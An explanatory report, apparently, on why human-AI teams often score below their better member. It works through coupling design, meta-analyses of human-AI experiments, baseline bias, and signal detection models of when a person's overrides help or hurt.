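# Why a human-machine team can do worse than its best member

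## The claim that poor coupling can waste a good human and a good machine

People often do skilled work alongside machines that can do the same work. Doctors read scans that a program has also read, pilots share the flying with an autopilot, and chess players consult engines. Such a pair often does worse than its better member would alone, even though the work could always be left to that member. One of the older explanations blames this more on how the person and the machine are joined than on the skill of either.

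Suppose a radiologist and a program each judge whether the same 100 scans show a tumour. Alone, the radiologist is right on 80 and the program on 90. Both are right on 74 scans, only the program on 16, only the radiologist on 6, and neither on 4. Now the radiologist sees the program's answer and makes the final call. The two disagree on 22 scans. She has no good way to tell who is right, so she sides with the program about half the time, which keeps 8 of its 16 correct answers and 3 of her own 6. The pair scores 74 + 8 + 3 = 85, better than the radiologist but worse than the program. They would have scored 90 if she had always accepted the program's answer, and 96 if she had chosen correctly whenever they disagreed.

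The radiologist and the program form a *joint system* when they are treated as one unit with one score. Its *best member* is whichever of the two does better working alone on the same task, here the program. A *loop* is a repeating cycle of observing, deciding, acting and observing the result. The radiologist runs one when she looks at a scan, orders another view and looks again. *Coupling* is the way one member's output enters the other's loop, including what passes between them, when, and with what authority. In the example, the program gives a bare answer before the radiologist decides, and she may overrule it. Showing her the answer only after she has written down her own, or attaching a probability to it, would change the coupling without making either member better at reading scans.

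The in-between score from the invented numbers also appears in real experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found this pattern, on average, across human–AI combinations.

### Woods's imagined consultant

The claim goes back at least to David Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*. Expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, were fashionable at the time, and Woods imagined a typical one that acted as a consultant. The user starts a session, and the machine controls what data the user must supply. It then outputs a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides the solution.

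Designers judged such a machine by whether its solutions were usually correct. Woods found that this left the user as an interface between the machine and the world, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

Woods saw trouble in both the authority and the filtering. The person stays responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject a finished answer. Woods called this a double-bind, and expected people to escape it either by finding reasons to reject everything or by never overriding the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override were too serious. When a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, he noted, authority and responsibility generally move together. Hardly anyone knew how well people could filter a machine's good solutions from its bad ones. Doing so presumably takes some expertise, which a person who no longer solves problems may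 lose. Woods quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that laid out everything except the last five wires. The engineer who had to finish the job did not know why the program had placed anything where it did, and had to rethink the problem from the start.

He concluded that with such poor "cognitive coupling" the joint system would probably do no better than the machine alone, and might do worse. He based the possibility of doing worse on mathematical models of alarms with human monitors. In one of these, Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, found that the best alarm setting for the machine alone is not the best for the pair. The consultant was hypothetical, so the article diagnoses a design without measuring its performance.

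### Loose and tight coupling

Leslie Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* (2018) starts from a loop that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd drew from his study of fighter combat: observe, orient (make sense of new information in light of what one already knows), decide, act. Blaha gives the machine its own loop and joins it to the human's in two ways. What can go wrong depends on how closely the two loops connect.

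In the loose arrangement, the loops run side by side and exchange messages. A message from the machine is one more thing for the person to observe, so it has no effect until the person's next observation step. Each member can work at its own pace, as an operator and a drone do when they lose contact over contested airspace and exchange information later. However, messages take effect late, and one member may act before the other's message arrives.

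In the tight arrangement, one member's action is what the other observes. Someone who manages satellites sees only what the machine displays about them, and the machine takes the operator's commands as input. A distortion on either side therefore directly distorts the other's view of the world. If one member drops out, the joint activity stops, or the machine continues without information that only a person could have provided. Blaha seems right that a machine can be "out of the loop" as well as a person, though people discuss the machine's case much less.

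Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for failures at the points where the human and the machine interact. They imagine a program that recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. The recommendation might change too often to act on, or the controller might take too long to understand it. After enough of this, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations or start accepting them without understanding them, and in either case a landing order that is good on paper does not help.

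### The argument in four steps

The case against poor coupling can be set out like this:

1. The performance of a joint system depends on the coupling as well as on each member's skill.
2. Common couplings lose information, or let one member spoil the other's good output.
3. A team cannot simply ignore its weaker member, because it often does not know who is right in a given case.
4. So the whole can fall below its best member.

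Premise 1, that coupling matters at all, is easy to show. The radiologist and the program could score anything from 74 to 96, depending only on how they settle their 22 disagreements. Knowing when to believe a program is arguably a skill, so a bad score may partly count against the radiologist. But no test of the radiologist alone would measure that skill, and whether she can use it depends on what the program shows her.

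In *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming*, Pete Trautman (2017) makes a much stronger claim than the argument above requires. He argues that prevailing designs fail even when the machine performs perfectly and knows perfectly what the human intends. He blames the step that combines the human's and the machine's decisions into one.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found evidence of lost information (premise 2) in a large experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants had the help of a language model, while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with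 participants, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of cases, and it reached the participants' final answers in fewer than 34.5%. Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out part of the scenario. In their replies, the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at keeping the right ones.

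People using the models did worse than both the models alone and the control group, which had no models. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer ones may get a fuller account from a user. That would improve the coupling more than the medical knowledge, which the old models already had.

Woods returned to the problem of poor coupling forty years later in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). The paper describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients from past intensive-care cases. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than with none, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Some of the cases that went wrong were ones that nurses handled easily on their own. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary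 strengths on paper, but the coupling let the algorithm's errors cancel the nurses' strengths.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 skin specialists answered dermatology questions, then saw the answers of a model called CORA, with its cited sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

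The physicians did improve, but the counts also allow a comparison with the machine. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that physicians first got wrong, and wrong in 48 of the 521 that they first got right, so it was right in 644 of 736, or 87.5%. The pair did better than the physicians alone but worse than CORA alone, much like the invented radiologist and her program.

### Why not ignore the weaker member?

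A radiologist who scored 80 and knew that the program scored 90 could accept all its answers, and the pair would score 90. Premise 3 is therefore a little too strong. A team can match its best member if it knows who is better on average, and it needs to know who is right in each case only if it wants to do better than that.

Still, the premise holds in most real settings. The averages often come from other patients or other conditions, and the member that does better on common cases may do worse on rare ones. If a hospital employs someone to catch the machine's errors, that person can't do the job by accepting every answer.

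Having each member report an honest degree of confidence also helps less than one would hope. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions and members who are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 60% of the cases to which a member gives a 60% chance turn out positive. They prove that any fixed rule for combining the members' probabilities into one answer will, in some settings, do worse than even the least accurate member, unless the rule always follows the same member, except possibly when another member is completely certain.

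A small invented example shows how this can happen. A doctor and a program assess thirty patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Program's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 30% | ill |
| 6 | 30% | 60% | ill |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | well |
| 14 | 30% | 30% | well |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. Of the ten patients to whom the doctor gives a 60% chance of being ill, six are ill, and of the twenty to whom she gives 30%, six are ill. The same holds for the program. If each calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50%, each alone is right about 20 of the 30 patients. If the pair instead follows whichever member is more confident, it calls all twelve disputed patients well, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is. All twelve are ill, and the pair is right about only 14 patients overall. Averaging the two probabilities gives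 45% for each disputed patient, so the pair again gets 14 right.

Calibration describes each member's record separately, so it doesn't show what a disagreement between them means. Someone who had kept records of both would have noticed that in this example disagreement always means illness. Peng and colleagues point to learning from such records as one way to avoid the problem, and to independent errors as another. Trautman wants a guarantee that a team never does worse than either member. The theorem doesn't refute him, because he has in mind a broader class of tasks than yes-or-no questions, but it suggests that such a guarantee requires knowledge about the members, not just a clever fusion rule.

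Conclusion (4) then follows, but only as the claim that the team *can* do worse than its best member. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### The opposite case

Other people look at the same pairs and focus on the 96 rather than the 85. The radiologist gets six scans right that the program gets wrong, and a good enough coupling would use those correct readings. On this view, three conditions can raise a team's performance above that of its best member.

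With redundancy, both members can do the job, so one can catch or replace the other's failure. Woods thought this might suit problems such as human memory lapses, though he asked whether two members who work differently would be more reliable than two who duplicate each other. Communication lets each use what the other knows. He cited studies of people seeking help with a university computer. In the bad sessions the adviser asked for facts and gave a solution, while in the better ones the two shared control and identified the problem together. He argued that people and machines usually have partial, overlapping expertise, and that integrating it can produce better results than either could alone.

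Coordination means deciding who does what and who defers to whom. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists some of the things a team has to decide in advance: who is more competent at each task, when to collect independent judgments before any discussion, when to accept a recommendation automatically, and when to settle a dispute with a physical experiment.

Both sides can accept premise 1. They disagree about how often real teams can meet these conditions, and at what cost.

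### Where a person has to check the machine

In many settings, law, professional rules or custom require a person to check the machine, so the better member can't be left to work alone. Morey and colleagues cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST as examples of guidance that calls for human oversight without examining how the AI changes the overseer's judgment. Oversight has purposes besides accuracy, above all accountability. But a rule that only requires a person to be present may not reduce errors, because that depends on how the person and the machine are coupled.

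*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" hides what the person does, and recommends asking what effect the person has on the decision. If there is no evident effect, the human is probably there for show. That question is useful, but it also matters whether the effect is good or bad. The radiologist with her 100 scans has an effect, since she overrides eleven of the program's answers, but eight of the answers she overrides were right.

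## Measuring a team against its best member

Whether a human-machine team counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. Let H be the human's average score alone, M the machine's, and T the team's, where higher is better. The team shows *augmentation* if T is greater than H, and *synergy*, which many papers call complementarity, if T is greater than both H and M. Augmentation often occurs without synergy, when the team outscores the human but not the machine.

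In one experiment, people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. They were right 55% of the time on their own, a program was right 73%, and people who saw the program's answers were right 69%. The team therefore did 14 points better than people alone (T − H = 14) and 4 points worse than the program alone (T − M = −4). A study that only compared people with and without the program would have shown the 14-point gain, but not that the program did better alone.

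A hospital choosing a program that a person has to check anyway mainly wants to know about augmentation, or whether the person does better with the program than alone. If either the person or the program could do the job alone, a team without synergy, meaning one that does no better than its best member, is hard to justify on performance.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The fake-review experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues is one of 106 that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined into a single estimate in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched peer-reviewed English-language papers from January 2020 to June 2023 for original experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Papers also had to report the number of participants and enough information to calculate how much their scores varied. Of 5,126 search results, 74 papers qualified.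 The 106 experiments supplied 370 effect sizes because many had several conditions or measures. The selection rules exclude tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone at all, where a team might have the most to offer.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others time or quality, so the results had to be converted to a common scale, Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

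For each comparison, Vaccaro and colleagues took as the best member whichever of the human and the AI had the higher average. They also compared the teams with other baselines:

| Team compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The worse of the two | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

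The average team therefore scored between its two members, as the radiologist and her program did together. Thomas Malone called the loss "our most surprising finding" in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*.

If anything, the teams did slightly better than the AI alone, so replacing every team in the sample with its AI would probably have gained nothing on average. A gain would have required choosing the human for some tasks and the AI for others, and knowing in advance which was better at each. The best-member baseline assumes that knowledge. An organisation can acquire it by testing the human alone, the AI alone and the team, as Michelle Vaccaro recommends in the same article, but many have not done so.

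### Who was better alone

The average loss combines two opposite results. Teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54, from 249 effect sizes), but better than the human alone when the human was better (g = 0.46, from 121).

Cabrera's experiment shows both patterns. Similar participants, using the same interface and a program that was again right 73% of the time, also classified pictures of birds. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the program, so the team beat its best member by nine points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine, and that someone who can barely spot a fake review can't tell when the program has spotted one.

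This may be right, but the split could also arise without any difference in judgment. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision. Suppose that when people disagree with the program on a yes-or-no question, they favor their own answers, keeping 90% of their correct ones but accepting only 50% of the program's correct ones. If the person is right in 16 of 22 disagreements and the program in 6, the team gets 14.4 + 3 = 17.4 right, a little better than the person's 16. If the program is right in 16 and the person in 6, the team gets 8 + 5.4 = 13.4 right, clearly worse than the program's 16. The same habits produce synergy in one case and a loss in the other, because when the person is the better member, she can match the baseline by not changing her mind.

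*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in medicine. In four settings, including reading MRI scans and heart traces, the AI was better alone, and people corrected too few of its errors for the pair to beat it. In one endoscopy setting, people corrected more of the AI's errors and the pair showed synergy.

Teams did worse than their best member on decisions, where people choose among fixed options or give a number (g = −0.27), and seemed to do better when creating something such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference. The average effect rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those published in 2023,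 which might have meant that researchers were learning to build better teams.

### The same comparison with generative AI

The next set of studies did not show the same rise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they are meant to repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than humans alone, with an average g of 0.53.

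This time a paper qualified even if it had not tested the AI alone, and most had not. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow a comparison with the best member, and in those experiments the teams did worse on average (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight experiments with outlying results still leaves a loss of 0.20. The 54 experiments may be unusual. For example, researchers may be more inclined to test an AI alone when they suspect it would do better alone, and that would exaggerate the average loss.

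The agents only accepted peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments presumably used models that are now well behind the best. The 2024 split suggests that better models won't remove the loss, at least for decisions that a person makes with an AI's advice, because the person can worsen the result more when the AI is further ahead.

Automated extraction introduces its own errors. An agent built on a different company's model rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. That is reassuring, but finding no mistakes in 30 papers is still compatible with mistakes in as many as one paper in ten. The human checks were about as small, and the researchers call them a sanity check.

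Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for *moderators*, features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. Experiments that divided the work, for instance by giving the human and the AI different sub-tasks, showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to tell whether this made a difference. Augmentation was also larger when the AI was stronger alone, when it gave explanations, and when the participants were not crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The 2024 analysis had a different result for explanations.

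None of this shows that dividing the work *causes* a team to do better. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without an AI, but nobody randomly assigned experiments to divide the work or not. The experiments that divided it may also have had more skilled participants or tasks that were easier to divide, and the analysis examined each feature separately, so it did not account for such differences. It also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. If twenty features made no difference, on average one would still have a p-value below 0.05. The result for synergy is therefore a good reason to run experiments on the division of work, but not yet a good reason to reorganise workplaces such as hospitals.

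### Is the higher score really the better member's?

Using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline biases the comparison against the team. Suppose that a human, a machine and their team would each score exactly 80% in the long run. In an experiment, chance makes each score a bit too high or too low. The researcher takes the higher of the human's and the machine's scores as the best member's, and that score tends to be above 80%. On average, the team then appears to do worse than its best member, although all three are equally good.

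One can work out the size of this bias. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2

Let x and y be the measured scores of two equally good members, with independent, normally distributed errors and the same standard error s (the typical size of the error). The higher score equals the average of x and y plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so all the bias comes from the half-gap. The difference x − y has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2s/√π. The bias is half of that, s/√π, or about 0.56s. With a standard error of 2 points, the baseline is about 1.1 points too high. The bias shrinks quickly as the true gap between the members grows, falling to about 0.05s at a gap of two standard errors.

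This bias probably doesn't explain all of the losses in the two meta-analyses. If an experiment tests n people in each condition, the standard error is about 1/√n in units of Hedges' g. The bias is at most about 0.11 with 25 people per condition and 0.06 with 100. It could produce the whole loss of 0.23 in the 2024 meta-analysis only if the typical experiment had about six people per condition and two equally good members.

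However, scores also depend on which questions the researchers happened to pick. Some experiments in the 2024 analysis used as few as 15 images. With 15 images, the measured accuracy of a program that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting reflects only the variation among people. If everyone sees the same 15 images, an easy set raises the scores of the person, the program and the team, so some of the error cancels out when those scores are compared. It is therefore hard to say how much bias remains.

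Neither the reviewers nor the researchers raise this problem in the reports and replies that *Nature Human Behaviour* published as *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the paper covered only 25 papers and proposed a new test based on the ratio of average scores. One reviewer advised playing down the ratio, and the researchers dropped it and extended the review. At another reviewer's request, they added separate estimates for the cases where the human was better alone and those where the AI was. These changes improved the paper, but the baseline remained the higher measured score, without a correction, and the 2026 update uses the same baseline. One remedy would be to identify the better member on half of the questions and measure its score on the other half.

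Chance can also make a team look better than it is. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people who saw an AI's answers did better on all three tasks than either people or the AI alone. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed the data, treating the questions as a sample from the many that the researchers could have asked. The advantage held up on two sets of product reviews, at 3.6 and 4.8 points. On questions from a law school admission test it was 4.2 points, but with only 20 questions the interval was wide enough to include zero, running from −2.1 to 9.9.

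*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports that people managing stock with a language model beat the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements by about 10%. Resampling the participants showed that the result was unlikely to be due to who took part. But everyone faced the same three sequences of customer demand, so it is less clear that the gain would hold for other sequences.

### What an average accuracy leaves out

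Even a perfectly measured average would be a poor predictor of how a particular team performs. In the 2024 analysis, 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from something other than sampling error. The true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 (variance 1.19), nearly five times the average loss. If they follow a bell curve, about four in ten are positive. Similarly, among decision tasks that measured accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes were above zero. Since many teams beat their best member, the average loss does not show that human-machine teams generally fail. The moderators explain only part of the difference between teams.

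The sample also reflects what researchers find convenient to study. Nine in ten of the 2024 effect sizes concern decisions, over 40% come from crowdworkers, and in nearly all of them a person receives an AI's output and then decides. These experiments don't show whether a radiologist who has worked with the same program for five years does better than a crowdworker who started using it ten minutes ago, or whether she has stopped looking carefully.

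A reviewer of the 2024 paper raised a different objection, that hospitals and courts keep a person involved mainly because they worry about rare and serious errors, which barely affect average performance. Suppose the program from the earlier example makes 10 errors on 100 scans, two of them missed tumours and eight false alarms. The pair makes 15 errors, all of them false alarms. If a missed tumour does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the program's errors do 2 × 20 + 8 = 48 units of harm and the pair's do 15, so the pair is much safer even though it is less accurate. In reply, Vaccaro and colleagues added a recommendation to weigh errors by the harm they do.

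The objection shows that accuracy can be the wrong score. It is a weaker argument against the best-member baseline, since one can compare the harm the pair does with the harm its less harmful member would do alone. Whether people catch the rare serious errors also needs to be measured. The score can also include speed and money. Accountability is harder to include, because a patient may reasonably want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis even if the doctor's involvement makes it no more accurate.

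### A stricter comparison

The radiologist's program alone scored 90, but choosing the right answer whenever the radiologist and the program disagreed would have given 96. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) uses the second kind of figure as its baseline, taking the better prediction in each case and then averaging across cases. This baseline is never lower than the best member's score, so it is a more demanding test.

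This baseline is so demanding that some teams can't beat it. A team that always adopts one of its members' answers can at best equal the 96, as Ferrario proves for any task. On yes-or-no questions, with the usual ways of scoring probabilities, a team also can't beat it if the team's probability always lies between the two members' probabilities. Ferrario thinks this baseline may suit high-stakes settings. But it would be odd to call a pair that scores 95 a failure when its best member scores 90. The baseline seems more useful as a ceiling, because the gap between it and the best member's score shows how much a better coupling could gain.

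In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), an AI alone was right on 65.3% of 3,957 items related to safety. Groups of people without assistance were right on another 12.7%, so a perfect choice between the two would have scored 78.0%. None of the methods in the study reliably captured this gain. The possible gain was smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), where people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Combining the two raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. A team's failure to beat its best member is little evidence of how well the members were combined if even a perfect choice between them would barely score higher. Poor combination is a much more likely cause when a perfect choice would score far higher, as in the safety study.

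A pair that talks may exceed the ceiling by reaching an answer that neither would have given alone. Riedl and Weidmann looked for this in data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. They report "synergy" of 16 to 24 percentage points, but that figure is the pairs' gain over people alone, which this report calls augmentation. The pairs also showed synergy as this report defines it, since people with GPT-4o scored higher than either people alone (55.5%) or GPT-4o alone (71%).

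On questions that both members would probably have got wrong, the pairs beat the more accurate member for each question by an estimated 4.6 points. Pairs in which the person was unusually good at working with the model also beat this benchmark, by about 7 points. These estimates come from a statistical model and have wide intervals, but they suggest that pairs can do more in conversation than choose between two finished answers.

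### Should synergy be the goal?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, doubt that synergy should be the main standard for a team, for four reasons. First, there is no good theory of how synergy comes about. Second, people can establish it only once they know the right answers, so it does not help a doctor who has to decide now. Third, it concerns only relative accuracy, so two incompetent members can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and a team may achieve it overall while doing worse for some group of patients. Fourth, it doesn't measure how large the gain is or what resources it took.

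The first two complaints seem weaker than the others. One can measure whether a team beat its best member without knowing why, and every measure of accuracy requires knowing the right answers. The complaint about relative accuracy is more serious. If an AI is perfect at a task, no team can beat it, yet a doctor who accepts all its answers forms a perfectly reliable team with it. Synergy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good team.

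Their alternative starts from someone who has to rely on the team's output, such as a patient. According to a view in philosophy called *computational reliabilism*, the patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if a reliable process produced it. Ferrario and colleagues treat the human, the AI and the way they work together as that process. A record of synergy is then one piece of evidence that the process is reliable. Other evidence includes whether the method meets the field's standards, whether the doctor is suitably trained, and whether the hospital monitors errors and retests the system after updates. They provide a checklist for reporting this evidence and advise regulators not to require synergy by law.

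They also put a price on the gain. Let Δ be the reduction in error compared with the best member, c the cost of working together, and λ the smallest reduction that an institution considers worth one unit of cost. The net gain is

Δ − λc

Suppose the radiologist and her program together reach the ideal 96 correct scans out of 100, making 6 fewer errors than the program alone. If working together takes 100 extra minutes and the hospital wants at least 0.05 fewer errors per extra minute, the net gain is 6 − 5 = 1. If it takes 200 extra minutes, the net gain is 6 − 10 = −4, and her time would be better spent elsewhere. In another example, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Combining their judgments makes them slightly more accurate but delays trials, so the laboratory sensibly doesn't do it in every case.

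The formula is a clear improvement on a simple yes or no, but its result depends heavily on λ, and hospitals may choose very different values. The wider proposal has a weakness that synergy lacks, because it gives no fixed weights to the different kinds of evidence. A hospital whose team does worse than its program alone could point to its training courses and audits instead, whereas a comparison with the best member is harder to explain away. The checklist does include the scores of the human, the AI and the team, and a hospital that published all three would at least have to say what it gained in return for any loss in performance.

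## When the machine advises and the human decides

In most of the experiments behind these averages, a machine gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it. To compare such a team with its machine, we only need to count *rescues*, where the team is right but the machine alone would have been wrong, and *spoils*, where the team is wrong but the machine alone would have been right.

Let b be the share of cases that both the machine alone and the team get right, r the share of rescues and s the share of spoils. The machine's accuracy is b + s and the team's is b + r. Subtracting one from the other leaves

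T − M = r − s

Suppose a machine alone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a person alone gets 800. When she sees the machine's answers before deciding, she corrects 30 of its 100 errors but changes 50 of its 900 correct answers to wrong ones. The team gets 900 + 30 − 50 = 880 right, 80 more than she would have alone but 20 fewer than the machine. Her solo score matters only because it affects which of the machine's answers she changes, and whether she changes them for the better.

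She put right 30% of the machine's errors and spoiled less than 6% of its correct answers, which sounds like a good record. The trouble is that there were nine times as many correct answers to spoil. If the machine's error rate is e, and the person rescues a fraction ρ of its errors and spoils a fraction σ of its correct answers, then

T − M = eρ − (1 − e)σ

The team beats the machine only if ρ/σ is larger than (1 − e)/e, where e is the machine's error rate. For a machine that is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 9, and her ratio of 5.4 is too low. For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 99. Someone whose overrides improve a mediocre machine may therefore make an excellent one worse, even if she is just as careful with both.

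On yes-or-no questions, every override either corrects a wrong answer from the machine or replaces a right one with a wrong one, so the team beats the machine exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. Here, 30 of the 80 overrides were right, so the team did worse than the machine. With more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves the score unchanged.

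### When considering advice makes things worse

A pair can also do worse than both of its members. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) gives an example with a program that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user accepts half of the program's advice but can't tell good advice from bad. After considering and rejecting advice, the user has less time left to solve the problem and is right only 40% of the time. The pair is therefore right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55% of the time.

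In 1,000 such cases, the machine gives 700 correct answers. The user rejects 350 of these and still reaches the correct answer in 140, so 210 correct answers are lost. The user also rejects 150 wrong answers and corrects 60 of them. Together they get 700 − 210 + 60 = 550 cases right.

Some ability to tell good advice from bad helps, but perhaps less than expected. If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, the pair's accuracy rises to 66%, still below the program's 70%. With these numbers, the user would have to judge the advice correctly about 78% of the time to match the program.

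Lehner and colleagues think one should assume that users lack this ability unless there is strong reason to think otherwise. They argue that assuming users have it means supposing that the worse problem solver can outdo the better one before even working on the problem. This seems too pessimistic, since it is often easier to check an answer than to find one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see at once that the patient lacks its main symptom. Training can also improve the ability. Lehner and colleagues cite an experiment in which even a basic understanding of how an expert system worked made people much better at using it.

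### How strong the evidence has to be

How well a person overrides the machine depends on how good her own evidence is and how strong it has to be before she acts on it. *Signal detection theory*, which dates from the 1940s, separates these two factors.

Signal detection theory treats a radiologist's impression of each scan as a number, which is higher when the scan looks more suspicious. Scans with tumours tend to produce higher numbers than healthy scans, but the two groups overlap. The standard version assumes that the numbers in each group form a bell curve and that both curves have the same spread. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the number above which she reports a tumour.

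If d′ is 1 and her criterion lies midway between the curves, she reports a tumour on 69% of the scans that have one (her hit rate) and on 31% of the healthy scans (her false alarm rate). If she lowers the criterion by half a standard deviation, the rates rise to 84% and 50%. She finds more tumours, but she is no better at telling the two kinds of scan apart. One can recover her sensitivity from the two rates:

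d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1. Both of her criteria give a d′ of 1.

The best criterion depends on how common tumours are and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If half of the scans have a tumour and both mistakes are equally bad, the midpoint is best. She should demand stronger evidence of a tumour when tumours are rarer, and accept weaker evidence when missing one does more harm.

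A machine's answer changes how likely a tumour is, so the person deciding should change her criterion too. Robinson and Sorkin set out this idea in 1985 as the *contingent criterion model*. In the model, the machine answers first, and the person then uses a lower criterion after an alarm and a higher one after no alarm. She treats the machine's answer as evidence to weigh together with her own, as Woods thought people should.

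Take again the machine that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the person who gets 800. Suppose that half of the cases have a tumour, that each of them is equally accurate on both kinds of case, and that they err independently. After an alarm, the odds are nine to one that there is a tumour. She should therefore override the alarm only if her own evidence favours a healthy scan by more than nine to one. Her d′ is 1.68, and the formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* puts her best criterion after an alarm at

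ln(1/9) / 1.68 = −1.31

or 1.31 standard deviations below the midpoint. After no alarm, it lies equally far above it.

Judging alone, she would disagree with the machine on 260 of the 1,000 cases. With these criteria, she overrides it in only about 46, rescuing 32 and spoiling 14, and the team gets 918 right. In the original example she rescued almost as many, 30, but spoiled 50 because she overrode the machine on evidence that was too weak.

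Even the ideal user gains only 18 cases. At least one of the user and the machine is right in 980 of the 1,000 cases, but when they disagree she has no direct way to see which is right, and her own evidence is rarely strong enough to show her.

### When a second judge is worth having

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, work out the most that a person can gain from a machine that gives only yes-or-no answers. If the person's sensitivity is d′H and the machine's is d′A, the best possible sensitivity of the pair is approximately

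√(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 d′H d′A)

A pair gains the most when its members are equally good. If both have a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3, which would raise accuracy from 69% to 74% when half of the cases are positive. If the machine's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair can reach only about 2.06, which would raise accuracy from the machine's 84% to just under 85%.

The pair reaches these figures only if the person gives the machine's answers the right weight. Someone who gives them too little weight performs more like a person working alone, and someone who gives them too much performs more like the machine. Either mistake can do little harm when the person and the machine are equally good, but when the machine is much better, the possible gain is tiny and slight undue distrust is enough to push the pair below the machine.

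The formula assumes the two members' errors are independent, and shared errors would reduce the gain further. But it covers only detection. Meyer and Kuchar point out that a machine may also save the person effort or help her follow the situation, which could justify using it even if she detects no more than before.

### The best alarm for the machine and for the pair

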